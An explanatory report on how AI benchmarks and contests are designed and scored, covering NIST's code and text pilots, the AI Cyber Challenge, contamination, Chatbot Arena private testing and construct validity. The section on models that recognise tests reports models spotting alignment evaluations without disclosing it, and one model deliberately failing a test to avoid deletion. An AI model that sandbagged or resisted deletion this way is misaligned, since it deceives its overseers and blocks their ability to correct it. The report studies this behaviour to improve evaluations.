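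NIST's code pilot measures how well AI systems write unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code with chosen inputs and check what comes back. The pilot is meant to help developers make language models better at writing these tests for elementary Python code (Fontana, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot): Code Challenge Evaluation Plan*). Many coding benchmarks use hidden tests to judge programs written by a model. NIST instead has the model write the tests and judges them by running them on hidden programs.

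### The code pilot's design

For its first round, NIST (2025) prepared 50 specifications, or short descriptions of what a program should do. Forty described a single Python function of at most 15 lines, and ten described one or two functions of at most 30 lines each. NIST adapted some of them from HumanEval and MBPP, two public collections of short problems that may have been in models' training data.

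Each specification has three hidden programs. The first is correct, the second gives a wrong result for some valid input, and the third lacks many of the checks that should reject invalid input.

Teams used NIST's fixed prompt and also prompts of their own, which they could word freely but which could not include human-written tests. They could also write a program from the specification and give it to their system to test. Teams sent NIST the system's raw output along with the tests, and could correct the layout but not the tests. NIST did not run the systems, so it had to trust teams to follow this rule.

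NIST calculates five scores for each prompt:

1. The share of problems with correct tests, meaning tests that pass on the correct program
2. The share with correct tests that also catch the first faulty program
3. The share with correct tests that catch both faulty programs
4. The share with correct tests that catch both and run every line of the correct program
5. The average line coverage of the correct tests, meaning the share of the correct program's lines that they run

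The first score means little alone, because a test that checks nothing passes on every program. Catching faults means little alone too, because a test that always fails catches all of them. (One sentence in the plan would count even that test as correct, but NIST's worked example uses the stricter definition.)

The scoreboard could also mislead readers, depending on how NIST calculates the scores for catching faults. According to NIST, these columns count only programs with correct tests. Suppose a team writes correct tests for 10 of the 50 problems and catches both faults in all 10. Its score is 100% if NIST divides by 10, but 20% if it divides by 50. A team that writes correct tests for all 50 problems and catches both faults in 45 would score 90% either way, which is worse than the first team under one method and far better under the other.

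### A worked example

The function `add` from NIST's sample prompt is one of the practice problems. `add` must raise a TypeError, Python's standard error for a value of the wrong type, if either input is not an integer. The first faulty program returns `x + 2*y` instead of `x + y`. The second returns `x + y` without checking the inputs.

The plan's sample test checks that `add(2, 3)` equals 5 and that `add("abc", 5)` raises a TypeError. The correct program passes both checks. The first faulty program returns 8 for `add(2, 3)`, so the test catches it. The second lacks a type check but still passes, because it returns 5 for `add(2, 3)` and Python itself raises a TypeError when a program tries to add text to a number.

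The sample on NIST's website uses `add("abc", "def")` instead. Python can join two pieces of text, so the program without the check returns "abcdef" and the test catches it. A small change to the other input can lose a fault just as easily:

| Tests | Correct program | Program with `x + 2*y` | Program without type check | Lines run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `add(2, 3)` is 5; `add("abc", 5)` raises TypeError | Pass | Caught | Missed | All |
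| `add(2, 3)` is 5; `add("abc", "def")` raises TypeError | Pass | Caught | Caught | All |
| `add(2, 0)` is 2; `add("abc", "def")` raises TypeError | Pass | Missed | Caught | All |

NIST's scoring appendix gives the same results as the first row except for coverage, which it lists as 33%. That must be a mistake, because the two calls together run every line. `add(2, 3)` runs the type check and the line that returns the sum, and `add("abc", 5)` runs the check and the line that raises the error. The mistake doesn't affect the fourth score here, since the test has already missed a fault. But if the scoring software made the same mistake with the website's version, a test that deserved full marks would fail the fourth score.

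All three tests in the table run every line, yet only one catches both faults. Line coverage measures which code a test runs, but a test can run a line without checking its result. *RM -RF* (2026), a paper on predicting the quality of tests without running them, describes evidence of this from a study at Meta, in which engineers accepted many AI-written tests that ran no additional lines but caught substantially more planted faults.

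The Meta study used mutation testing, in which researchers plant many small faults in a program and count how many the tests catch. NIST's pilot does this on a very small scale, with two faulty programs per problem. The website's test gets full marks but includes no negative numbers, so it would miss a program that returned `x + abs(y)`, which ignores the second number's minus sign. Since a short program takes very little computing time to run, NIST could add ten or twenty faulty programs per problem and measure the tests' quality much more precisely.

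### When the specification is unclear

In Python, True and False count as the integers 1 and 0. Someone who knows Python well could reasonably read the `add` specification as allowing them and write a test that `add(True, 1)` equals 2. NIST's correct program rejects True and False with a TypeError, although the specification does not mention them.

That single check would make the whole set of tests incorrect, and the team would get no credit for the problem, however good its other tests were. Tests that expected a TypeError instead would pass on the correct program and catch the one without the type check, so a team's score would depend on guessing NIST's preference.

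The risk of failing grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 1% chance of conflicting with a choice that the specification leaves open, a set of 3 has about a 3% chance of failing, and a set of 20 has about an 18% chance. The fixed prompt requires a comprehensive set that covers unusual cases, so a system that follows it closely could score below one that writes a few safe checks.

Teams could also learn NIST's preferences from the practice problems, which came with the hidden programs. A team that noticed how `add` treats True and False could add this to its own prompts but not to the fixed prompt. Part of any advantage of custom prompts might therefore come from knowing NIST's conventions.

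This kind of error is common in code benchmarks. *CodeAssay* (2026) audited 138 programming tasks and found 28 whose tests required behaviour that the description did not state. In 7, the reference solution failed or contradicted its own tests. Larger tasks have the same problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a benchmark of changes to whole software projects, flagged 200 tasks for faults including unstated requirements and instructions that contradicted the tests.

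For the second round, NIST revised the specifications to clarify the correct output for unusual inputs. The `add` example on its website still has the old wording. NIST also raised the submission limit from one a day to ten.

### The missing results

NIST scheduled preliminary results for 26 September 2025 and 13 March 2026, but it has not published a report on either round. In September 2026, NIST's list of publications included the code pilot's plan but no results. In October 2026, NIST's GenAI page listed no new code challenge.

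When NIST reports the results, a higher score in the second round alone will not show that the systems improved, because clearer specifications and more submissions could also raise it. A better comparison would use teams that entered the same system in both rounds, and NIST expected teams to be able to do this without adjustments. Any rise in these teams' scores would roughly measure how much the unclear specifications had lowered their first-round scores.

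### What short problems can still show

Problems of 30 lines are tiny by the standards of late 2026, when developers test models on changes to whole software projects. They are a poor way to rank the strongest systems. If most of these systems solve nearly all 50 problems, the ranking will depend on two or three problems, each worth two percentage points.

Some of the remaining failures may also be due to errors in the programs that NIST treats as correct. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) ran stronger tests on the reference programs in HumanEval and MBPP, which are supposed to be correct. Of 164 programs from HumanEval, 17 failed, as did 8 of 91 from MBPP. At that rate, about 5 of NIST's 50 reference programs would be wrong, and a perfect set of tests might score only 90%. NIST rewrote the problems it borrowed, so its own error rate could be much lower, but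 it should check every problem that the best systems fail before blaming the systems.

Short problems are more useful for finding out what a system does wrong. Anyone can work through the `add` example by hand and see why a test missed a fault. With a program of a million lines, the cause could be anything from a misread instruction to a full disk. NIST could use short problems to study specific behaviours, such as whether a system tests invalid input without being told to, or how much a better prompt helps. Short problems also suit small, cheap models, which may still fail often enough for scores to distinguish between them.

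Skill on short problems may not carry over to large ones. A test for one part of a large program often has to set up other parts first, which a 30-line function rarely requires. *XREPOTEST* (2026) compared 14 models on writing tests for whole code repositories, using mutation testing for three programming languages. The models that did better overall also tended to catch more planted faults. NIST could run some of the same models on its 50 problems to see whether they rank in the same order.

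### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in which teams built systems that had to find and repair security flaws in real software without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviews the contest's design and results in detail. Several of its authors belonged to the winning team, though others came from two other teams and the organisers.

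Seven of the contest's 42 initial teams reached the final, and DARPA (2024) awarded each $2 million. In the final, their systems worked for about 143 hours on open-source C and Java programs that ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had no internet access during the rounds except to approved models and the resources needed to build them, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account.

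The organisers planted 63 flaws in the scored programs. They wrote most of them specially, drawing on past flaws, so that the models could not have seen them in training. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to one.

A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points | What it had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 | Supply an input that triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program |
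| Patch | 3 to 6 | Repair the flaw and keep the program working |
| Assessment of a warning | 0.5 to 1 | Judge whether an automated warning describes a real flaw |
| Bundle | −7 to 7 | Link the findings that concern the same flaw |

Proofs, patches and assessments lost up to half their value over time. The organisers also reduced a team's points on a task if many of its submissions were wrong. A team that was right half the time lost 6%, and the penalty became more severe at higher error rates.

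In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could earn points for repairing it, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. The organisers dropped this rule for the final and tested each patch against every team's proofs, so the entries helped to make the answer key, as in TREC.

### What the systems found

The seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of the flaws found. The systems repaired 80% of the flaws they found.

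These totals combine the work of all seven systems, so no single one did as well. The winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 31 correct patches:

| Team | Final score | Correct patches | Spending on computing and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
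| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first reported 18 of these and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the systems repaired 12. These are the contest's most persuasive results, because the organisers could not have made these flaws unusually easy to find.

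DARPA's average cost of about $152 per successful task needs more caution. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, enough for about 2,360 successes at that price. Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions of all kinds after removing duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one faulty system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 43 repaired flaws gives about $8,300 each, though that spending also covered everything else the systems found.

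### What decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability accounts for most of the differences in score. Trail of Bits and Theori competed well early on and then almost stopped scoring, probably because one program, the network tool Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Even the winning system failed, without warning, on every task from one of the Java programs.

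Strategy also affected the scores. Theori would have come second without the accuracy penalty, but it submitted 43 wrong patches and finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. A low score could therefore mean that a system was bad at finding flaws, that it crashed or that its team took too many risks.

To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues ran standard methods on the same 63 flaws in a laboratory. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs to make it fail, found 34 of them. Two general patching programs, when given proof of each flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33 of the flaws. A system that applied such methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three.

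Using language models, six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, often by working out an unusual file format or studying a recent change to the code. The systems used models from 2025, however, and Zhang and colleagues note that models' security skills jumped in early 2026, so the final probably understates what such systems can do now.

The researchers recommend that organisers of future contests enter their own baseline systems and record enough of each system's activity to explain its failures later. The organisers' logs served mainly for monitoring and scoring, so even with full access to them the researchers could often only guess why a system had stopped. They also suggest a track with a small budget, since few volunteer developers could afford hundreds of dollars per task.

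### Patches that pass the checks

The laboratory experiments also showed that running code does not reveal every error. The automatic checks confirmed that the software built correctly, the known attack no longer worked and the existing tests passed. Claude Code, one of the two patching programs, produced 53 patches that passed every check, but experts who read them found 20 wrong. Of the other program's 57 passing patches, they found 26 wrong.

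Some of these patches hid a symptom without fixing the cause, for example by stopping an endless loop after a fixed number of iterations. Others introduced new errors. One stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, which no existing test checked.

Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote stronger tests for a widely used benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the old ones had accepted from the top 30 entries, and all 30 entries changed rank. Writing better tests, the skill that NIST's pilot tries to measure, would therefore also make other contests more accurate.

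Until such tests exist, a contest on real software needs human judges, who cost far more than running the model. Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, and a person took about a week to check them.

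## Hidden test data, repeated submissions and contamination

Even a well-written test gives misleading scores if participants can study it beforehand. Many organisers send out the test items and withhold only the answers. In a sequestered test, the organiser instead runs each system on data that participants never see.

NIST withheld only the answers in its text pilot. According to Iyer and colleagues, detector teams downloaded the summaries, ran their software on their own computers and each uploaded a file of scores. NIST's servers graded the files and sent the results to each team's private page.

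A team could have read the summaries and submitted its own guesses, or trained its detector on the summaries. NIST forbade both, though it allowed a detector to adjust itself while working through the test set if it discarded the adjustments afterwards. NIST had to rely on the teams' honesty because a file of scores does not show how a team produced them.

### The 2026 entry rules

The second text challenge is sequestered. In its February 2026 plan, NIST asks generator and detector teams to submit a Docker image, a file that bundles a program with everything it needs to run. NIST runs the image on its own servers as a container, a process isolated from the rest of the machine. The container can read one folder of inputs and write to one folder of outputs. Teams must finish all training and tuning before they submit.

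This arrangement keeps the test data at NIST and lets NIST rerun any surprising result. It also excludes companies that will not hand over a copy of their software, which may include some that sell detection as an online service. Prompter teams need to submit only a file of prompts.

Containers have no network connection by default, so a system cannot send test items to its developers or get outside help, but it also cannot search the web. A detector's fact-checking tools can use only reference material included in its container image. NIST's system description form lists Wikipedia and news feeds as possible sources, but a container without network access could use only saved copies of them.

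NIST makes an exception for systems that call commercial models as part of a larger process. These may connect to approved services, such as GPT and Claude on Microsoft's cloud or Gemini on Google's, with access keys that NIST supplies when the program starts. Without this exception, the contest would exclude every system built on the leading commercial models. But the exception also sends test prompts to outside companies, including some whose models are being tested. NIST may have contracts that stop the companies from keeping the prompts, but its plan does not mention any.

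NIST requires fixed settings, which make results repeatable but mean that a generator is judged on a single text per prompt, even if that text is unusual. NIST asks for identical outputs only "if applicable", which is prudent because commercial services can return different texts even with fixed settings.

Citing security and compliance, NIST admits only models from US companies or institutions and also bans fine-tuned versions of foreign models. The ban adds little security when a model runs in a sealed container, with no connection through which to leak anything. It also narrows the contest considerably. The detector that won PAN's 2025 contest was a version of Qwen3-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and would be ineligible. Detectors will also not be tested on text from Chinese generators, which propagandists are free to use. Since detectors can fail completely on unfamiliar generators,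 a good score in this challenge would be weak evidence that a detector can recognise such text.

Finally, teams may not enter an unmodified commercial model. They have to add something substantial, such as further training or a search through stored documents. This keeps NIST from receiving many near-identical entries that only forward prompts to GPT. NIST will run the unmodified models itself as baselines, so readers can still see whether the teams' additions made a difference.

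Sequestering test data prevents outsiders from checking it for mistakes. Auditors were able to find faulty tasks in coding benchmarks only because they could read the tasks. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) discusses the risks of evaluators hiding part or all of their method. NIST could reduce the risk of undetected mistakes by letting an independent auditor inspect the data under a secrecy agreement.

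### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a system's training data. Keeping test items hidden prevents this only if they were not already published. NIST's text pilot reused human summaries from DUC, and its code pilot adapted problems from the public collections HumanEval and MBPP, so a language model may have been trained on some of this material years before the contests.

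A generator that had memorised the DUC summaries could pass as human by copying them, but contamination could help a detector even more. A detector that had stored the 180 human summaries could score those at 0 and everything else at 1. Its AUC and Brier score would be perfect, but it would flag every new human text as AI-written.

Contamination can also lower a detector's score. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model and treat predictable text as machine-made. A human summary that the model had memorised would be very predictable, so the detector might flag it. Without knowing what was in each model's training data, nobody can tell whether contamination raised or lowered the pilot's scores.

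In the code pilot, a model could score higher by remembering the tests that come with HumanEval and MBPP. NIST rewrote the problems it borrowed, which makes the old tests less useful but does not remove the advantage of having seen similar problems. To measure that advantage, NIST could write new problems of the same difficulty and compare each system's scores on the new and rewritten problems.

Training on material that only resembles a test can greatly raise a model's score on it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers fine-tuned a model on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples, keeping the total amount of training the same. On ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons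 when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The model improved little on other tasks.

The experiment shows that a model can more than double its score on one kind of test without becoming much better at anything else. It did not directly measure contamination, because it involved no leaked test items. For the 2026 challenge, NIST will give teams a development set of sample topics and texts, which could raise scores in a similar way, though every team will get the same set.

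### The luck of repeated entry

One team, 18126, made 92 of the 161 detector submissions in the third round of NIST's text pilot. A team that submits many versions and reports the best one can gain from luck alone. If a detector has no skill, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

where m is the number of AI texts and n the number of human ones. Each generator submission from the second generator round contained 45 summaries, and the test set had 180 human ones. The standard error is therefore √(226 / 97,200), or 0.048, and about two-thirds of guessing detectors would score between 0.45 and 0.55. The best of 92 independent guesses would, on average, be about 2.5 standard errors above 0.5, which is 0.62.

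The gain depends on how many AI texts the comparison includes:

| AI texts compared with the 180 human ones | Standard error | Average best of 3 guesses | Average best of 92 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a first-round generator submission) | 0.094 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 45 (a second-round generator submission) | 0.048 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| 1,503 (the whole test set) | 0.023 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Luck on this scale cannot explain AUCs above 0.99, but it could easily change the ranking of detectors whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

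The last two columns assume independent guesses, but a team's versions usually share most of their code, and 92 near-copies of one detector would gain hardly more than a single entry.

The formula also treats the texts as independent, but summaries of the same topic are related. Each topic had four human summaries, and each second-round generator submission added one more. A detector that reacts to a topic's vocabulary would tend to score all five too high or too low, and this error partly cancels out when the AI and human summaries are compared, which narrows the spread. Shared authorship widens the spread, because all 45 AI summaries come from one generator and the human ones from ten people. An arbitrary rule, such as flagging long sentences, could then give an AUC far from 0.5. The true spread may therefore be smaller or larger than 0.048.

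A team that receives a score after every submission can combine random guesses into a result that beats its best single guess, without any software examining the texts. Suppose it submits 92 sets of random numbers and learns the AUC of each on the whole test set. It then reverses every set that scored below 0.5, which makes each set slightly better than chance, and averages all 92. The small advantages add up, so the average would have an AUC of about 0.66. If the team learned each set's AUC against a single generator submission with 45 summaries, it could reach about 0.8 against that submission.

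Iyer and colleagues report nothing like this in the pilot. But honest developers do a milder version of it whenever they keep the changes that raised their score and drop the ones that lowered it. Some of the changes they keep will have helped only on that test set.

### Limits, fresh data and less feedback

The organiser has to restrict how much teams learn from their scores. Sealed containers are not enough, because a program can compute the same arbitrary number for a text every time it runs.

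The simplest restriction is a cap on submissions, which NIST will announce at the start of the 2026 challenge. The submission format has prompters number their entries from 1 to 3, which suggests a limit of three. That limit would cut a guessing detector's average best score against 45 AI summaries from 0.62 to 0.54. In its code pilot, NIST instead raised the limit from one submission a day to ten, so a team could have made 920 submissions over the 92 days of the second round.

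Using new data for the final ranking would work better still. A detector that had done well on the practice set only by luck would, on average, score 0.5 on items that no earlier submission had been tested on. The text pilot did this only in part, because 100 of the 180 human summaries in the third test set had already been in the second, and teams had received scores on them. NIST could still check whether this mattered by comparing each team's false-alarm rate on those 100 summaries with its rate on the 80 new ones. The 2026 challenge is due to have two scored phases, so NIST could keep a separate test set for the second.

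An organiser can also give less feedback, for example by rounding the scores or publishing them only after the deadline. Stanford AIMS kept the data for its 2026 competition hidden but returned a result for every submission over about three months. To compensate, it planned to review the top submissions by hand and required the final top ten teams to publish their code. A reviewer would soon notice a program whose predictions did not depend on the questions.

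### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena let some developers test model variants privately and publish only the scores they chose. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had models on the same leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

To measure the benefit, they entered two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

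The site's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, and the intervals of the two different versions overlap as well. But a developer exploits this noise by publishing only the higher score. The identical copies had margins of roughly 20 points either way, or a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average.

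Developers can gain more than this if their variants really differ in quality. How much more is unclear, because Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 from 20. Part of the gain would be legitimate, since a developer that finds and releases a better variant has improved its product.

LMArena also said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as there was capacity. Singh and colleagues found no variants from academic laboratories between January and March 2025, and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. They recommend publishing every score permanently and allowing each developer perhaps three private variants at a time.

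The site is now called Arena, and its policy, updated in April 2026, requires developers to confirm that the model they tested is identical to the one they release. If it is not, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version. A developer could still obey this rule while testing many variants and releasing the one with the luckiest score.

Private testing also gives developers more data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives every prompt that users send to that model, and the researchers estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Training on such data raises scores on similar prompts, so the companies that test most also have the best material to train on.

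### AITE

In July 2026, NIST launched a permanent sequestered testbed called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. In its road map, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a task and an unpublished data set, and learn how well leading models perform. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in the order they arrive. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests but will accept only a few new ones at first.

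There are three tests so far, all of which use images. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists their sizes, and NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for a single openly available model from autumn 2025, which NIST calls "Example Model 1":

| Task | Trials | Score (lower is better) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge whether a measurement shows one, two or no quantum dots (tiny structures that trap single electrons) | 641 | 0.27 (mean squared error) | 0.24 to 0.30 |
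| Judge whether software has correctly identified a set of genetic variants | 10,000 | 0.561 (average error rate) | 0.549 to 0.572 |
| Decide whether three video frames show a public safety event | 3,000 | 0.069 (weighted cost of errors) | 0.031 to 0.104 |

On the genetics task, the model did slightly worse than a coin toss, which would have an average error rate of 0.5. These results show that the testbed works, but not how well the leading models would do.

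AITE avoids two weaknesses of the older contests. NIST says it will post the results of all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them, so a developer cannot hide its failures as it could on Chatbot Arena. The results also come with confidence intervals, which the published analysis of the text pilot did not give for its leaderboard scores. However, the road map sets no limit on repeated submissions, and NIST would need to keep data providers from entering their own models in tests built on their data.

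NIST promises in its *FAQs* to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret. Owners of medical or police data might therefore contribute material they could never publish. NIST also warns that a model's results on these few tasks may not carry over to others.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that has never seen a test's questions may still recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers this as one of several trends that make oversight harder. In the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

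That figure is like a detector's true positive rate, so interpreting it also requires a false positive rate, which here is how often the model suspects a test in ordinary conversations. If that rate were also 96%, the model's suspicion would not distinguish tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour in tests could still be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. If the rate were low, the test results would be much less reliable.

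Developers often look for such suspicion in the reasoning a model writes before answering, but the model may not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the US policy institute IAPS, cites earlier results from the UK institute on Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the correct answers to a test and then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

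Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters more for NIST's generators than for its detectors, which only have to score texts. A chatbot asked for a misleading article might write one because the request looks like part of a test, yet refuse the same request from a real propagandist. NIST's input files could reveal the test, since they pair a request for an accurate text with a request for a misleading one on every topic. NIST could check for this by sending the same generators some of the misleading requests on their own, phrased as an ordinary user might phrase them, and comparing how often they comply with each version.

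## What a score shows about what a system can and cannot do

Even a correct score from a well-guarded test may be poor evidence for the claim that people base on it. Psychologists met this problem when they began to test traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They used the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models. A model that does well on a reasoning test with high construct validity can in some sense reason, but a high score on a test with low validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

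Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, generally valid for measuring skill at school maths. They are more cautious about treating the same scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

### From a score to a claim

In the abstract of their report on NIST's text pilot, Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors remain "reasonably effective". Put more simply, AI summaries can be told from human ones. The best evidence is the detector from team b3cd9, which had an AUC of 0.9972 against most of the generators in its list of near-perfect results. Getting from that number to the general claim takes five premises:

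1. The task represents the ability.
2. The metric captures success.
3. The entrants represent the best available systems.
4. The test resembles real use.
5. The result still holds for newer models.

The detector may have learned to recognise the ten NIST assessors who wrote the human summaries. Suppose it flags none of their 180 summaries. Because only ten people wrote them, the detector could still routinely flag the work of up to 26% of writers (at 95% confidence), even if NIST had picked the ten at random from all writers. If the summaries were 180 independent samples of human writing, the same result would put the false positive rate below 1.7% at the same confidence level.

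The premise about the metric is well supported for b3cd9's detector, which also had Brier scores close to zero. It is weaker for entries that ranked the summaries well but were poorly calibrated.

Only 13 teams took part. The absence of other generator teams matters most, because a better generator might have refuted the claim, whereas a better detector would have strengthened it. The premise is therefore weakest for generators, where the pilot had six teams and two OpenAI baselines.

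NIST excluded texts that a person and an AI had written together. If a magazine editor receives 800-word reviews, some of them polished with a chatbot, those reviews differ from NIST's test texts in length, subject and kind of authorship. Such gaps between tests and real use are common, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

The premise about newer models is the weakest. The baseline models date from 2023 or earlier, and Iyer and colleagues note that detectors are often tied to specific generators and may do badly on unknown ones. The later PAN and NTIRE contests are better evidence because the best detectors also did well against newer generators, but their developers had trained them for those contests. The results support the more modest claim that people with examples of current AI output can often build a good detector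 for it.

If each of the five premises independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%. A narrower claim needs fewer premises. For example, the claim that one detector separated nearly all the summaries in 26 generator entries from those of ten NIST assessors depends only on the metric.

Iyer and colleagues also say that AI summaries increasingly resemble human writing. The pilot offers little support for this claim, since GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than GPT-3.5's.

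### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a system finds a security flaw in a program, it can find that flaw, given the tools, time and help it had. To dispute this, a sceptic has to show that the system cheated or got lucky. A failure has many more possible causes. The prompt may have been poor, the system may have lacked a tool, or the team may have given up too soon.

Elicitation is the work of getting the best performance out of a system, using methods that range from careful prompts to external tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as part science and part craft, and says its methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks.

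In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe how their organisation, Palisade Research, opened two March 2025 hacking contests to AI agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions on a computer. Entrants had to break into systems or decode files to find hidden strings of text. For the first contest, the organisers used their own agent to set the difficulty so that AI would solve about half the challenges, but four of the seven agents solved 19 out of 20.

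| Agent | First contest (20 challenges) | Second contest (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, from a start-up | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's agent based on Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| Palisade's older agent, React&Plan | 14 | 2 |

In the second contest, about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, and Palisade had not designed its agents for that. CAI's score shows that AI could solve at least 32% of such challenges, but someone who saw only the Claude Code agent's score might have concluded that the figure was 8%.

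The missing tools explain only part of the gap. About 20 challenges needed no outside machine, and the Claude Code agent solved at most five of those, so the second contest was probably also harder. The two agents may also have used different language models. But CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their software, while Palisade used Claude Code largely unmodified, with a prompt for this kind of contest.

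Effort can also mean computing time. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models succeeded more often, and solved some tasks for the first time, when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than those usual in cyber evaluations.

An organiser can make failures more informative by testing at several levels of effort. In another study, AISI raised the token budget step by step and recorded how performance changed. If a model is still improving at the largest budget, its failures at smaller ones are weak evidence of a limit. If its performance has levelled off, the remaining failures are better evidence, though a new tool or prompt might still improve the results.

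When a detector in a detection contest catches every summary from a generator, it shows that those summaries can be told from human ones, but not that the language model behind them is incapable of writing summaries that pass. The team may have prompted it badly. The claim that AI summaries can be told from human ones is therefore ambiguous. The pilot supports it well for the summaries that teams submitted, but hardly at all for all the summaries an AI could write.

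Petrov and Volkov suggest that funders offer prizes for elicitation, since a prize pool of $7,500 was enough for their first contest. NIST's new prompter role is similar in that several teams will write prompts for the same generators. Even if only one team's prompts yield texts that pass, that shows the generator can produce them.

### How common validity problems are

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used keywords to narrow them to 2,189. A language model then screened out clearly unsuitable papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 experts selected 445 papers that introduced a benchmark for language models. The experts recorded how the developers had designed and justified each benchmark.

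| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Used at least some test items because they were easy to obtain | 39.3% |
| Compared results with other benchmarks of similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

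Where developers gave a definition, the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different people.

Items chosen for convenience can subtly distort a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The human summaries in NIST's text pilot have a similar weakness because NIST took them from an older contest.

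The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their average agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out most of the tests that AI companies publish themselves. Still, 16% is so low that statistical testing would be uncommon even after allowing for moderate disagreement between reviewers.

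Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trace such problems to a missing step. Social scientists have long measured disputed ideas such as democracy and media bias, and they separate the question of what a term means from the question of how to measure it. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework with four levels, which also fits NIST's pilot:

| Level | General meaning | In the text pilot |
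|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | Human-like writing |
| Systematised concept | One explicit definition | Detectors give AI and human summaries the same scores |
| Measurement instruments | The data, software and rules that produce the numbers | The teams' detectors, the assessors' summaries and the AUC formula |
| Measurements | The numbers | An AUC of 0.4972, for example |

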